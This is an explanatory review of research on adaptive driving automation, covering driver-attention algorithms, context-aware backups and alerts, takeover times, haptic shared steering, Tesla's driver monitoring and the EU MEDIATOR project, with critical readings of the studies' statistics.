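Kircher and Ahlström (2017), in *Minimum Required Attention*, tried to define how much attention a driver needs. They found existing definitions of inattention hard to apply, and either too strict or dependent on hindsight. A very strict definition might count every look away from the road ahead as distraction, including a check of the speedometer. Under a definition that depends on hindsight, a glance counts as inattentive because a crash followed, so a car can't use that definition to decide beforehand. Medical Xpress' *How much attention do drivers need to pay?* (2016) pointed out that an exact definition might make it possible to detect inattention before anything bad happens.

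Their theory treats driving as a satisficing task, meaning one that people do well enough rather than as well as possible. Driving is also partly self-paced, because drivers can slow down when they need more time. Halin and colleagues explain that drivers who take in enough information for the situation count as attentive, even if they are drowsy or doing something else, such as eating a sandwich.

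A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 80 km/h travels 44 meters in that time. On a straight road with nothing in view for half a kilometer, the driver already knows that those 44 meters are clear. At a junction, the car may be going only 30 km/h and cover 17 meters, but the driver has to know about the traffic light, cars from both sides and anyone about to cross, all of which can change within two seconds. A driver can also fall below the minimum attention required without looking away from the road, for example by staring straight ahead throughout the approach and never checking the side road.

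A minimum like this can cover only foreseeable demands. If a tree has fallen just beyond a bend on a quiet road, the approach looks no more demanding than usual.

### Glance limits that change with the road

Software that applies the theory must track what the driver has looked at recently. AttenD, an earlier algorithm by Kircher and Ahlström, uses a two-second buffer that drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills when they look back. It classifies the driver as distracted once the buffer is empty.

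A driver who looks away for 1.2 seconds has 0.8 seconds left in a two-second buffer. If the buffer refills as fast as it drains, looking at the road for half a second raises that to 1.3 seconds. A second look away would then empty the buffer after 1.3 seconds, although neither look lasted two seconds. This would catch the quick back-and-forth glances that never triggered the backup in the CD experiment.

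However, the two seconds are the same on every road. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes a successor, AttenD2.0, which adds elements of minimum required attention. It has several buffers, so its requirements can depend on the situation. One buffer might cover the road ahead and another the mirrors, with the mirror buffer draining faster where traffic joins from an on-ramp. A driver who stared straight ahead past the on-ramp would have a full road buffer but an empty mirror buffer.

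Speed is the easiest context to add because every car measures it. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute concluded in *Improving methods to measure attentiveness through driver monitoring* that gaze direction isn't enough to determine whether a driver is attentive, and that algorithms should use at least speed as well. In two seconds, a car travels 17 meters at 30 km/h and 67 meters at 120 km/h. But speed is a poor guide to how demanding the road is, since drivers slow down where the road demands the most. An algorithm that simply allowed longer glances away from the road at lower speeds would be most lenient in busy junctions.

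### Measuring how demanding the road is

Halin and colleagues would base a measure of complexity on how people perceive and think, rather than on a count of objects, because many objects don't affect what the driver has to do. One factor they mention is visual masking, in which something is hard to see because something else overlaps it or quickly follows it. Another is joint attention, such as when a driver and a pedestrian exchange looks to work out who will go first. Both depend on how things relate to each other and to the driver, so a car could detect every object correctly and still misjudge the complexity.

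Nobody has a good way to compute this yet, but there are some rough substitutes:

- **Road type.** A car can look this up on a map. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compares crash rates within four classes of road, partly as a proxy for complexity. Tesla acknowledges that it can't yet sort the data from its whole fleet directly by traffic density, weather, lighting or the difficulty of the situation. A highway therefore counts the same at rush hour and at three in the morning.
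- **Drivers' ratings.** People can say how hard a road is to drive, but their answers also reflect their own state. In the cruise-control experiment, drivers gave the same roads higher ratings when they were doing mental arithmetic.
- **Predicted conflicts.** Software can estimate whether the car is about to run off the road or hit something. This is much easier than judging complexity, but it only picks up danger that is already close. A busy junction needs the driver's attention even when nobody is on a collision course.

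### Backup triggered by eyes alone or by eyes and road

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) used predicted conflicts and is probably the most direct test of whether context improves a backup. The researchers randomly assigned 91 university students to seven groups and excluded two students from the analysis, leaving 12 or 13 people in each group. The average age was between 23 and 25.

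- One group drove without automation.
- Two groups supervised automation that controlled steering and speed, one with a hand on the wheel and one without.
- Two groups drove with a backup that took over whenever they had looked away for too long.
- Two groups drove with a backup that took over only if they had looked away for too long and the software also predicted that the car would run off the road or hit another road user.

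For each kind of backup, one group could see on the dashboard whether the backup was on, and the other group believed they were driving an ordinary car.

The participants sat at a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel and pedals. Throughout the drive, which lasted less than three minutes, they also had to remember numbers that appeared on a laptop to the side and enter them with a mouse. Cabrall and colleagues didn't tell them whether driving or the number task was more important.

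When the backup took over, it steered to the center of the lane and gradually slowed down. The slowing was partly meant to penalize inattention. To predict conflicts, the software checked about 20 meters ahead for the edge of the road and 100 meters ahead for other road users. At 70 km/h, a car covers those distances in about one and five seconds.

Each drive included two surprise obstacles, a fallen tree after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. At 70 km/h, drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two seconds to respond to the motorcycle. Cabrall and colleagues programmed the automation to drive straight through both, to imitate a system that fails to detect an obstacle.

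The table combines the visible and hidden versions of each backup. "Off the road" means a front corner of the car was over the grass.

| | Backup by eyes and road | Backup by eyes alone | No automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under automated control | 17% | 56% | 0% |
| Share of time visually distracted | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Share of time off the road | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Collisions with the tree | 20 of 25 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 12 |
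| Collisions with the motorcycle | 13 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 12 |
| All collisions | 33 of 50 | 12 of 52 | 0 of 24 |

Adding the road situation cut the share of time under automated control from 56% to 17% (p < .001). Among drivers who could see when the backup was on, it also raised average satisfaction from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10 (p = .011). Part of the reason may be that the eyes-only backup kept slowing drivers down. Its users covered an average of 1,937 meters during the measured part of the drive, compared with 2,471 meters for those whose backup also considered the road situation.

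Hiding the backup made no significant difference to how much drivers looked away or how well they stayed on the road. Collisions were about equally common with the hidden versions (22 of 52) and the visible ones (23 of 50). But the drive lasted under three minutes, which gave people little time to start relying on a visible backup, so the experiment was a weak test of whether hiding it prevents that reliance.

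### Did safety suffer?

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that context reduced unnecessary automated control "without negatively impacting safety", because neither time off the road nor drivers' ratings of their own safety differed significantly between the two kinds of backup. But with about 25 people in each group, the comparison of time off the road is imprecise. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −2 to +4 percentage points. Drivers with context could therefore have spent twice as much time off the road without the experiment detecting it.

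The collision counts suggest that safety did suffer. Drivers hit the obstacle in 66% of cases with context, 23% with eyes alone, and never without automation. Cabrall and colleagues don't report testing these differences statistically, but the gap for the tree alone (20 of 25 drivers against 10 of 26) would be unlikely to arise by chance.

They argue that most of the collisions were caused by flaws in the setup rather than by drivers relying too much on the backup. Their account covers all 45 collisions with either kind of backup:

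- In 19, the driver was visibly trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation.
- In 18, the software malfunctioned. It either left a distracted driver in control or kept control from an attentive one.
- In five, there was no observation of whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.
- In three, the driver wasn't trying to avoid it. All three were in the groups with context.

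The automation was also scripted not to detect the obstacles, and it was on at impact in 21 of the 33 collisions with context and nine of the 12 with eyes alone. A real backup that detected the obstacles would presumably have braked. But the lack of detection can't explain the other 12 collisions with context, in which the automation was off. Some of these may have been malfunctions, since this backup should take over when a distracted driver is heading for an obstacle.

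A programming error made it harder for drivers to regain control. The team had halved the eye tracker's frame rate without updating the software that counted the frames, so the software took twice as long to class drivers as distracted (3.0 seconds of looking away instead of 1.5) and as attentive again (4.0 seconds of looking at the screen instead of 2.0). If the backup was already on when the motorcycle appeared, a driver who looked up at that moment would usually have hit the motorcycle before the software classed them as attentive.

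The backup with context could also return control once it no longer predicted a conflict. But if a driver swerved around the tree, the software might have classified the swerve as running off the road, taken over, and steered back toward the tree. Cabrall and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it would fit the collisions in which drivers were trying to steer away.

Speed also complicates the comparison. Drivers averaged about 60 km/h with context and 47 km/h with eyes alone, which would have given them about 5.8 and 7.4 seconds to respond to the tree. The motorcycle comparison is even less fair. Two minutes at 70 km/h is about 2.3 km, so many drivers with the eyes-only backup may not have reached the motorcycle before the measurements ended. This would make their total of 12 collisions in 52 possible encounters look better than it should.

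The collisions therefore don't prove that using context makes a backup more dangerous, but the experiment can't show that safety was unaffected either. Cabrall and colleagues say that because of the timing error, readers should rely only on the order of the conditions, not the exact values, and context ranked worst for collisions.

A backup that waits for a predicted conflict also starts later than one that responds to gaze alone, and here it had only about a second before the car left the road. Predicting the conflict earlier would leave more time but cause more false alarms, which adding the road context is supposed to reduce.

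The evidence that either backup is safer than driving without automation is also weak. Cabrall and colleagues describe time off the road as significantly lower with the backups than without automation (4% against 7%), but the p-value was .068, above their own threshold of .05. Drivers without automation also did better on the obstacles than drivers with either backup.

The backups compare more favorably with supervised automation. Drivers who supervised were visually distracted 75% of the time, against 54% for drivers with a backup. When the tree appeared, 10 of the 13 people supervising with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with two of the 13 supervising with a hand on it. Across both obstacles, supervising drivers failed to respond in 16 of 52 cases. Cabrall and colleagues compare this with three of 102 cases in which drivers with a backup didn't notice the obstacle or didn't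 try to avoid it. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from steering and brake records and the second from the experimenter's observations of drivers who crashed.

### Alerts that describe the road

A car can also use the road situation to decide when to warn the driver and what to say, without changing who drives. Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski tested this in a pilot study with seven people, *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*. Each person did two 15-minute simulated highway drives with Level 2 automation while watching short videos or looking things up on an iPad. Each drive included ten events that called for the driver's attention.

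The context-aware system displayed each upcoming event on the windshield and explained what the automation would do. If none of the driver's glances at the road in the last 30 seconds had lasted at least three seconds, it added a chime, a spoken description and a vibrating seat. Between events, it gave distracted drivers advice, such as watching for traffic at an on-ramp. The ordinary system responded only to gaze. It flashed a yellow light after seven seconds of inattention and a red one with vibration after 12. After 17 seconds, it sounded a tone and the driver had to take over. An experimenter ran both systems by hand while watching the drivers.

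| | Context-aware alerts | Gaze-only alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.99 | 5.07 |
| Trust rating | 5.79 | 5.09 |
| Self-rated awareness of events beforehand | 6.54 | 4.76 |
| Looking off the road with automation on | 60% | 52% |
| Looking off the road with automation off | 27% | 40% |
| Looking at the road in the seconds before taking over | 77% | 58% |

The most promising result is that drivers looked at the road more just before they took over, when it matters most. But they looked away more while the automation was on. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that drivers may have felt comfortable looking away because they trusted the system more. The rules for warnings may also have contributed. With the context-aware system, a driver who looked at the road for three seconds could then look away for almost half a minute before it reacted, whereas the ordinary system reacted after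 seven seconds. By the standard of minimum required attention, looking away more isn't necessarily bad if drivers look back at the right times, but ten planned events can't show how they would cope with an unplanned one.

The awareness ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The context-aware system had told drivers about the events, and they rated both drives side by side afterwards, so they could easily have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Pradhan and colleagues also pooled the answers to all their questions. Their satisfaction test treats 70 pairs of answers from seven people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

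The two systems also differed in more than context. Only one had speech and a windshield display, and drivers might have preferred it for those features even if its messages had come at random times. A cleaner test would give both groups the same displays and sounds, and vary only whether the timing of the messages depended on the road.

### Do any cars on sale do this?

Some cars already use the driver's gaze together with collision prediction, and Euro NCAP rewards those that warn or brake earlier when the driver is distracted. This changes when the car intervenes, but not how long the driver may look away. UN Regulation 171 sets the same maximum times for looking away on an empty highway as in dense traffic, although manufacturers can choose to act sooner.

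Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that whether drivers can text while using Full Self-Driving depends on traffic. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was close to letting people text while driving. In December, a user on X asked whether this was possible with version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

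Tesla's Model Y manual, however, told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features and said the car would display a reminder if its camera detected one. Texting while driving was also illegal in nearly every US state. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Rogelberg that letting drivers text would invalidate existing safety assessments, because it changes how the person and the system work together. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that almost a year after Musk's reply, Tesla's fine print still said drivers must watch the road.

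Informal tests offer some support for Musk's statement. *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025), from the enthusiast site Teslarati, covers driving in different levels of congestion and reports alerts to watch the road in heavy traffic. *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026) compares the car's driving styles. In the calm "Standard" style, an earlier build of the software had allowed about 80 seconds of phone use without an alert. The faster "Hurry" style allowed about 31 seconds of center screen use, and the fastest, "Mad Max", gave alerts even sooner.

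These were one person's drives in one car, with a phone in one case and the built-in screen in the others. They suggest that the limits vary with how the car is driving, but don't show how much of the variation comes from traffic, speed or chance. Even if the limit depends on the situation, 80 seconds is far longer than any limit in the experiments. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than two kilometers in that time.

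In *Article 39*, Tesla says that its warnings follow a protocol that "adapts to driving context and driver behavior". "Driving context" could mean traffic, speed or the type of road, and the document doesn't specify how much the permitted time changes.

In the same document, Tesla asks for an exemption from Regulation 171's ban on starting maneuvers during a warning. The exemption would weaken one existing link between the road and the driver's state, because the software could start a lane change whatever driver state it detected. Tesla points out that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed a driver-monitoring warning within the previous seven seconds. But a low warning rate shows that drivers were attentive only if the monitoring is strict, because a system that allows long looks away will also produce few warnings.

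The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has since approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance because of "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver. The European Transport Safety Council responded in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* by asking for a public description of that monitoring. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), Tesla had asked to keep the safety file behind the approval sealed. A published table of how long drivers may look away in different kinds of traffic would settle whether the car does what Musk says.

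## Changing the level suddenly or gradually

Adaptive automation changes who does what while the car is moving. Critics argue that every such change carries a risk of its own, even when the car has judged the driver and the road well. A driver who gets the steering back needs time to understand the traffic, may steer badly at first, and may not have noticed the change. If the level changes often, these problems could cancel the benefit of having a better level between changes.

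Most of the problems come from changes that give work back to the driver. Switching on lane centering takes little effort from the driver, but unless the trip ends first, every increase in automation is eventually followed by a decrease.

### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

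*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 meters. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so takeover times partly reflect how much time drivers are given, not just how fast they can take over.

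The table shows how takeover time changed when studies varied one factor at a time. Results based on only four or five studies are less certain.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
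| Traffic, compared with no traffic | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |

Holding a device slows a takeover much more than looking at one, probably because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. This is a problem when the system forces a return to manual driving, since a driver with a phone in hand is one of the slowest to take over.

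Takeovers in real cars could be slower than these averages suggest. Most of the studies had the same people take over several times, and people were about a second faster the second time. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Crashes depend more on the slowest responses than on the average, and Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied much more in conditions with longer average times (r = 0.82).

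### How well people drive afterwards

A driver can react quickly and still take over badly. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less time reacted sooner but used the controls more harshly and took longer to complete the whole takeover. A non-driving task can also make a takeover worse without delaying it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, cite an experiment in which drivers who had been reading a newspaper or watching a video reacted about as quickly as others but strayed 8 to 9 cm further in their lane.

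Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured what happens when the car gives no warning at all. Participants supervised automated steering around a bend in a simulator. In each 15-second trial, the car began to drift at some point, and the participants had to notice this and take over. The safety margin was the time the car would still have needed to leave the lane when they did:

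margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available (in seconds)

When the drift would take the car out of its lane in 3 seconds, the average driver took over after 1.59 seconds, leaving a margin of 1.41 seconds. With 6 seconds available, the average driver took over after 3.51 seconds, leaving 2.49 seconds. Drivers used about two-thirds of any extra time, but were still safer with more time. Listening for target letters, which occupied their minds but not their eyes, cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their steering corrections about 12% smaller for the same degree of danger.

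Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but they knew that watching for drift was their only task. Someone who has been supervising for an hour without incident would probably do worse. Responses also varied more within individual drivers (61% of the total variation) than between drivers (35%). A car that learned its owner's usual takeover time would therefore still predict the next takeover poorly.

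The effects can last well beyond the first input. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which steering during the first 20 seconds after a takeover was more erratic when the automation paced the takeover than when drivers did. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 500 meters in that time. The finding is a particular drawback for adaptive automation, because the system chooses when to change the level. It also suggests that the level should stay the same for much longer than 20 seconds after a handover, or the driver will spend much of the trip recovering from changes.

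### How much time to allow

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested whether one fixed warning time suits different situations. Fifty-seven people rode in a simulator at 100 km/h while doing a memory task, until they were asked to take over and steer around a crash ahead. They always had a time budget of 7 seconds, or 194 meters, before reaching the crash. Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometer and an easy, medium or hard memory task.

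Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made the takeovers worse on every measure. Drivers braked harder, turned the wheel further, came closer to a collision and felt less safe (all p < .001). A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but didn't significantly change how hard they braked or steered. These results are another reason for a car to bring the driver back before the road gets complex.

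Performance was best when drivers had 5 or 6 seconds left after taking control. This remaining time was 7 seconds minus the takeover time, so these drivers were the ones who had reacted within about 2 seconds. They may have been more skilled or in easier traffic. Liang and colleagues treat the remaining time as something a designer can set, but their experiment can't show that giving slower drivers the same amount of time would make them drive as well.

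In one proposed adaptive time budget, the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver expected to need 2 seconds would get 8.35, and one expected to need 5 would get 10.30. On average, these budgets were 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to what participants said they wanted, but the rule came from the same experiment, and nobody drove with it. The budget also drops oddly just above the 3-second threshold. A predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gives 9.35 seconds, but 3.1 gives only 8.40, so the slower driver gets less time.

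Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles by the same team, found that researchers had recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations varied partly because the studies differed in speed, task and what counted as a good takeover. Outcomes improved as the budget rose above what drivers needed, but got worse again when it was far too long, because drivers could mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Showing drivers how much time is left, as in trials of the European MEDIATOR system, might reduce this problem.

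All these budgets require the car to detect several seconds ahead that it will need the driver, which it can't do if its sensors miss an obstacle.

### Losing track of who is doing what

A driver can also be wrong about which features are on. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe this as a loss of mode awareness, which leads to mode errors, or actions that would be right in another mode but are wrong in the current one. For example, a car might switch off lane centering because the driver seems alert, but leave cruise control on. If the driver doesn't notice, they may wait for the car to steer around the next bend. The steady speed makes this mistake easier to make because the car still seems to be driving itself.

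Mode errors have contributed to accidents in aviation and industry. They are more likely when a system has many modes or can change mode automatically, and adaptive automation often has both features. Halin and colleagues list mode confusion among the risks of driving automation. They argue that gradual transitions would help drivers update their understanding of what the car is doing, but they haven't tested this. Their proposal also calls for finer distinctions between levels, which could make mode confusion worse by adding more modes.

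### Sharing the steering wheel

Most of the changes described so far are traded control, in which either the driver or the car does a task at any one time. In shared control, both do it at once, so the balance between them can shift gradually. The usual form in cars is haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the car's steering through the wheel. Basic versions are already on sale as lane-keeping assistance for drivers with their hands on the wheel. It works like this:

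1. The car uses its sensors to plan a path for the next few seconds.
2. It compares the steering angle needed for that path with the current angle and computes a guiding torque, or twisting force.
3. A motor applies some or all of this torque to the steering wheel.
4. The driver feels the wheel pull. They can relax their arms and let it turn, or tighten their grip and resist.
5. The wheel turns according to the combined torque, and the car repeats the calculation from its new position.

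In simplified form, ignoring friction and the forces from the tires, the torque on the wheel is:

wheel torque = driver torque + w × guidance torque

The authority weight w sets how much of the guidance reaches the wheel. Suppose the car computes a guidance torque of 4 newton-meters (N·m) to the right. The table shows the total torque for three drivers, with rightward torque as positive.

| Authority weight w | Driver pulls left (−2 N·m) | Driver relaxes (0 N·m) | Driver pulls right (+2 N·m) |
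|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.25 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| 1 | +2 | +4 | +6 |

When w, the car's share of the steering, is 0, the driver steers alone. At 0.25, a driver who pulls left while the car steers right can still turn the wheel left but feels resistance. At 0.5, the two forces cancel out and the wheel doesn't move, and at 1 the car's steering overrides the driver's. To hand back the steering gradually, the car could lower w from 1 to 0 over several seconds, so that the driver would feel the wheel getting lighter instead of losing the help all at once.

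Bhardwaj and colleagues compared haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer through the same wheel, with two kinds of traded control. In one, drivers took over by pressing a button. In the other, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h around ten obstacles per run, two of them invisible to the driver and another two undetected by the automation. Haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The button worked worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic intervention worked worst when the driver couldn't see one.

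However, combining driver and automation occasionally led to collisions with obstacles that both could detect. The drivers had been told to expect failures and kept steering throughout the 90-second runs. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether driver and automation can correct each other's mistakes, but not of re-engaging a driver who has stopped paying attention.

### Does adapting the guidance help?

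Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, changed w according to how tightly drivers held the wheel. Their 18 participants, 16 of them men, had an average age of 23.5. An armband measured muscle activity in the forearm as a sign of grip strength. The simulator held the car at 50 km/h while participants changed lanes and then changed back, five times in each of six conditions. They did this either attentively or while adding up numbers they heard every 3 seconds. The guidance was one of three kinds:

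- None, with w = 0.
- Fixed, with w = 0.25.
- Adaptive, with w falling from 1 for no grip to 0 for the driver's maximum grip. A driver using half their maximum grip would get w = 0.5.

Lane error in the table is the distance from the center of the lane after the first lane change.

| | Driver's steering torque | Lane error | Self-rated workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, no guidance | 1.03 N·m | 0.43 m | 43.7 |
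| Attentive, fixed | 0.73 N·m | 0.35 m | 43.0 |
| Attentive, adaptive | 0.63 N·m | 0.37 m | 40.6 |
| Distracted, no guidance | 1.03 N·m | 0.43 m | 71.4 |
| Distracted, fixed | 0.72 N·m | 0.36 m | 68.1 |
| Distracted, adaptive | 0.64 N·m | 0.32 m | 66.2 |

Adaptive guidance required less physical effort than fixed guidance (p < .001), and drivers preferred it. Wang and colleagues also conclude that it reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, but their data support this only weakly. Lane error was lower with adaptive guidance only in distracted drivers, and the difference was less than 5 cm and not statistically significant (p < .1). After the second lane change, the type of guidance made no significant difference to lane error (p = .650). It also had no significant effect on workload (p = .166).

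Even the clear result may be due little to adaptation. Drivers used only about 7% of their maximum grip on average, which corresponds to a w of about 0.93. The adaptive guidance was therefore usually almost four times as strong as the fixed guidance, and stronger guidance leaves the driver less to do. Average grip was also nearly the same in attentive and distracted drivers, so the system hardly adapted to distraction. A fairer test would compare the adaptive guidance with fixed guidance at a w of about 0.93.

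### Strong guidance in an emergency

*Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues, 2024) tested three strengths of guidance in a situation that drivers could hardly manage alone. Twenty-four people drove at 90 km/h on a simulated two-way road. Sometimes a motorcycle pulled out from behind an oncoming car into their lane, and the guidance steered toward the right edge of the lane to avoid it. The maximum torque was 3, 6 or 12 N·m. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 12 N·m is equivalent to hanging a weight of more than 6 kg from one side.

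Participants either watched the road or did a spot-the-difference puzzle on a touchscreen with their left hand on the wheel. An outcome counted as safe if the car missed the motorcycle by at least 20 cm and stayed on the road. The table gives the share of safe outcomes.

| Maximum torque | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Automation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 N·m | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 N·m | 63% | 30% | 100% |
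| 12 N·m | 72% | 51% | 100% |

At 3 N·m, the automation alone avoided every collision but always passed too close. An attentive driver improved on this, but at the two higher strengths, having a person on the wheel made the maneuvers less safe. Distracted drivers weren't looking at the road, so they had little reason to resist, yet at 6 N·m fewer than a third of their maneuvers were safe. A hand resting on the wheel may be enough to slow an emergency turn.

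Without any guidance, no participant got through the test safely. But Sarabia and colleagues collected little data on this condition and left it out of their statistical analysis. The comparison between attentive and distracted drivers also doesn't fully isolate the effect of distraction, because distracted drivers had lane centering on before the emergency, while attentive drivers could move freely within the lane.

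In this emergency, attentive and distracted drivers were both safest with the strongest guidance, 12 N·m. The gap between the two groups shrank from 45 percentage points at 3 N·m to 21 at 12 N·m, but safety alone was no reason to give attentive drivers weaker guidance. The case for adapting the guidance to distraction therefore depends on what drivers will accept. They were most satisfied with 6 N·m and found 12 N·m too strong.

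The automation also always detected the motorcycle. If it swerved for something that wasn't there, the driver would find it much harder to stop the swerve at 12 N·m than at 3 N·m. An attentive driver can recognize such a mistake, which is a reason to give them weaker guidance, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When driver and car disagree

The driver and the car can steer against each other. If a driver swerves left to avoid a pothole that the car hasn't detected, the guidance pulls right, back toward the planned path. Such conflicts can annoy the driver, make driving worse and even cause crashes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to reduce them by having the car plan each new path from the current steering angle, so that it followed the driver's apparent intention. The car could also lower w when the driver resists, as in the grip experiment.

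Both methods assume that the driver's hands show what the driver intends. The distracted drivers in the motorcycle experiment were holding the wheel while looking at a puzzle. A car that treated their grip as a sign that they wanted to steer would reduce its help when they most needed it. To avoid this, the car would also have to track where the driver was looking.

Sharing control can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the driver steers left with 2 N·m and the automation steers right with 1 N·m, the car follows a path that neither was steering toward. Sarabia and colleagues cite research showing that the driver gets the blame for a crash if they could have overridden the automation, even if people are known to be bad at supervising. Blaming the driver is easier to defend when the automation applies 3 N·m, which a driver can easily overcome, than when it applies 12 N·m, which is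 meant to overpower them. Sarabia and colleagues suggest steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel and the road wheels needn't move together, so the car could swerve without wrenching the driver's hands. The driver and the automation would no longer push against each other, but the driver would also no longer feel what the car was doing or be able to stop a swerve by holding the wheel.

Critics also doubt that shared control improves performance enough to justify these problems. De Winter and colleagues describe an earlier review that found only small gains over manual driving. Supporters reply that its main purpose is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors. The three researchers argued both sides and agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. On a quiet highway, little needs correcting, and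 constant small tugs on the wheel could annoy the driver more than they help. As traffic builds up, a car could move from traded to shared control before returning the steering completely, so that the driver is already holding the wheel when they need to steer, though they might still not have looked at the traffic.

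## MEDIATOR: trials of a complete adaptive system

Most of the experiments described so far tested one part of an adaptive system, such as its trigger or the way it returned the steering. The European Union's MEDIATOR project, which ran from May 2019 to April 2023, tried to build and test a complete one. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, led a group of universities, research institutes and car industry companies. Their system estimates how fit the driver and the automation each are to drive, now and in the next few minutes, and recommends switching control when the one not driving is fitter.

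The project had European predecessors. HAVEit (2008 to 2011) monitored drivers for drowsiness and inattention to help choose between several levels of automation. ADAS&ME (2016 to 2020) adapted driver assistance to states such as fatigue and stress, in trucks, buses and motorcycles as well as cars. Christoph, Cleij and colleagues nevertheless found in *Mediating between human driver and automation* (2019) that the idea was still fairly new in cars. A parallel EU project, i-DREAMS, also looked at driver, vehicle and environment together. Its *Description of the driving simulator experiment for identifying safety tolerance zones* (2020) covers tests of in-car interventions meant to keep drivers within a safe margin.

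### How the system works

MEDIATOR classifies automation by how long the driver can stop paying attention. Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Results of the on-road studies*, describe three modes:

- **Continuous Mediation.** The car assists, and the driver has to keep watching, as at Level 2.
- **Driver Standby.** The driver can do something else but must be able to take over within seconds.
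- **Time to Sleep.** The driver gets minutes of notice before having to take over, so they can even sleep.

The system checks the driver for fatigue, distraction and discomfort. According to the website Connected Automated Driving, it combines several factors into one fitness value and estimates how long the driver will stay fit for the current task or, if the driver is already unfit, how long it will take until they can safely drive by hand again.

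The automation gets the same treatment. Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* describes how the car estimates when each mode will become available or stop being available:

1. It matches its GPS position to a digital map, which gives the type of road, the speed limit, and the distance to features such as exits, tunnels and roundabouts.
2. It adds live information about traffic, roadwork and weather.
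3. It compares these conditions with the operational design domain of each mode. The scores that De Campos and colleagues gave to rain and sharp curves are one way to do this.
4. It calculates a most likely time, a best case and a worst case.

In MEDIATOR, "time budget" means the time left in a mode. It can be many minutes, unlike the time budgets of a few seconds in the takeover experiments.

The decision logic compares how long it will be before the driver and the automation each become fit or unfit to drive. A change of control works only if the one taking over becomes fit before the one in control becomes unfit. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final summary on the EU research website CORDIS, the logic can recommend a change of mode, try to make the driver fitter, or enforce an emergency action. It also supplies the information for the display.

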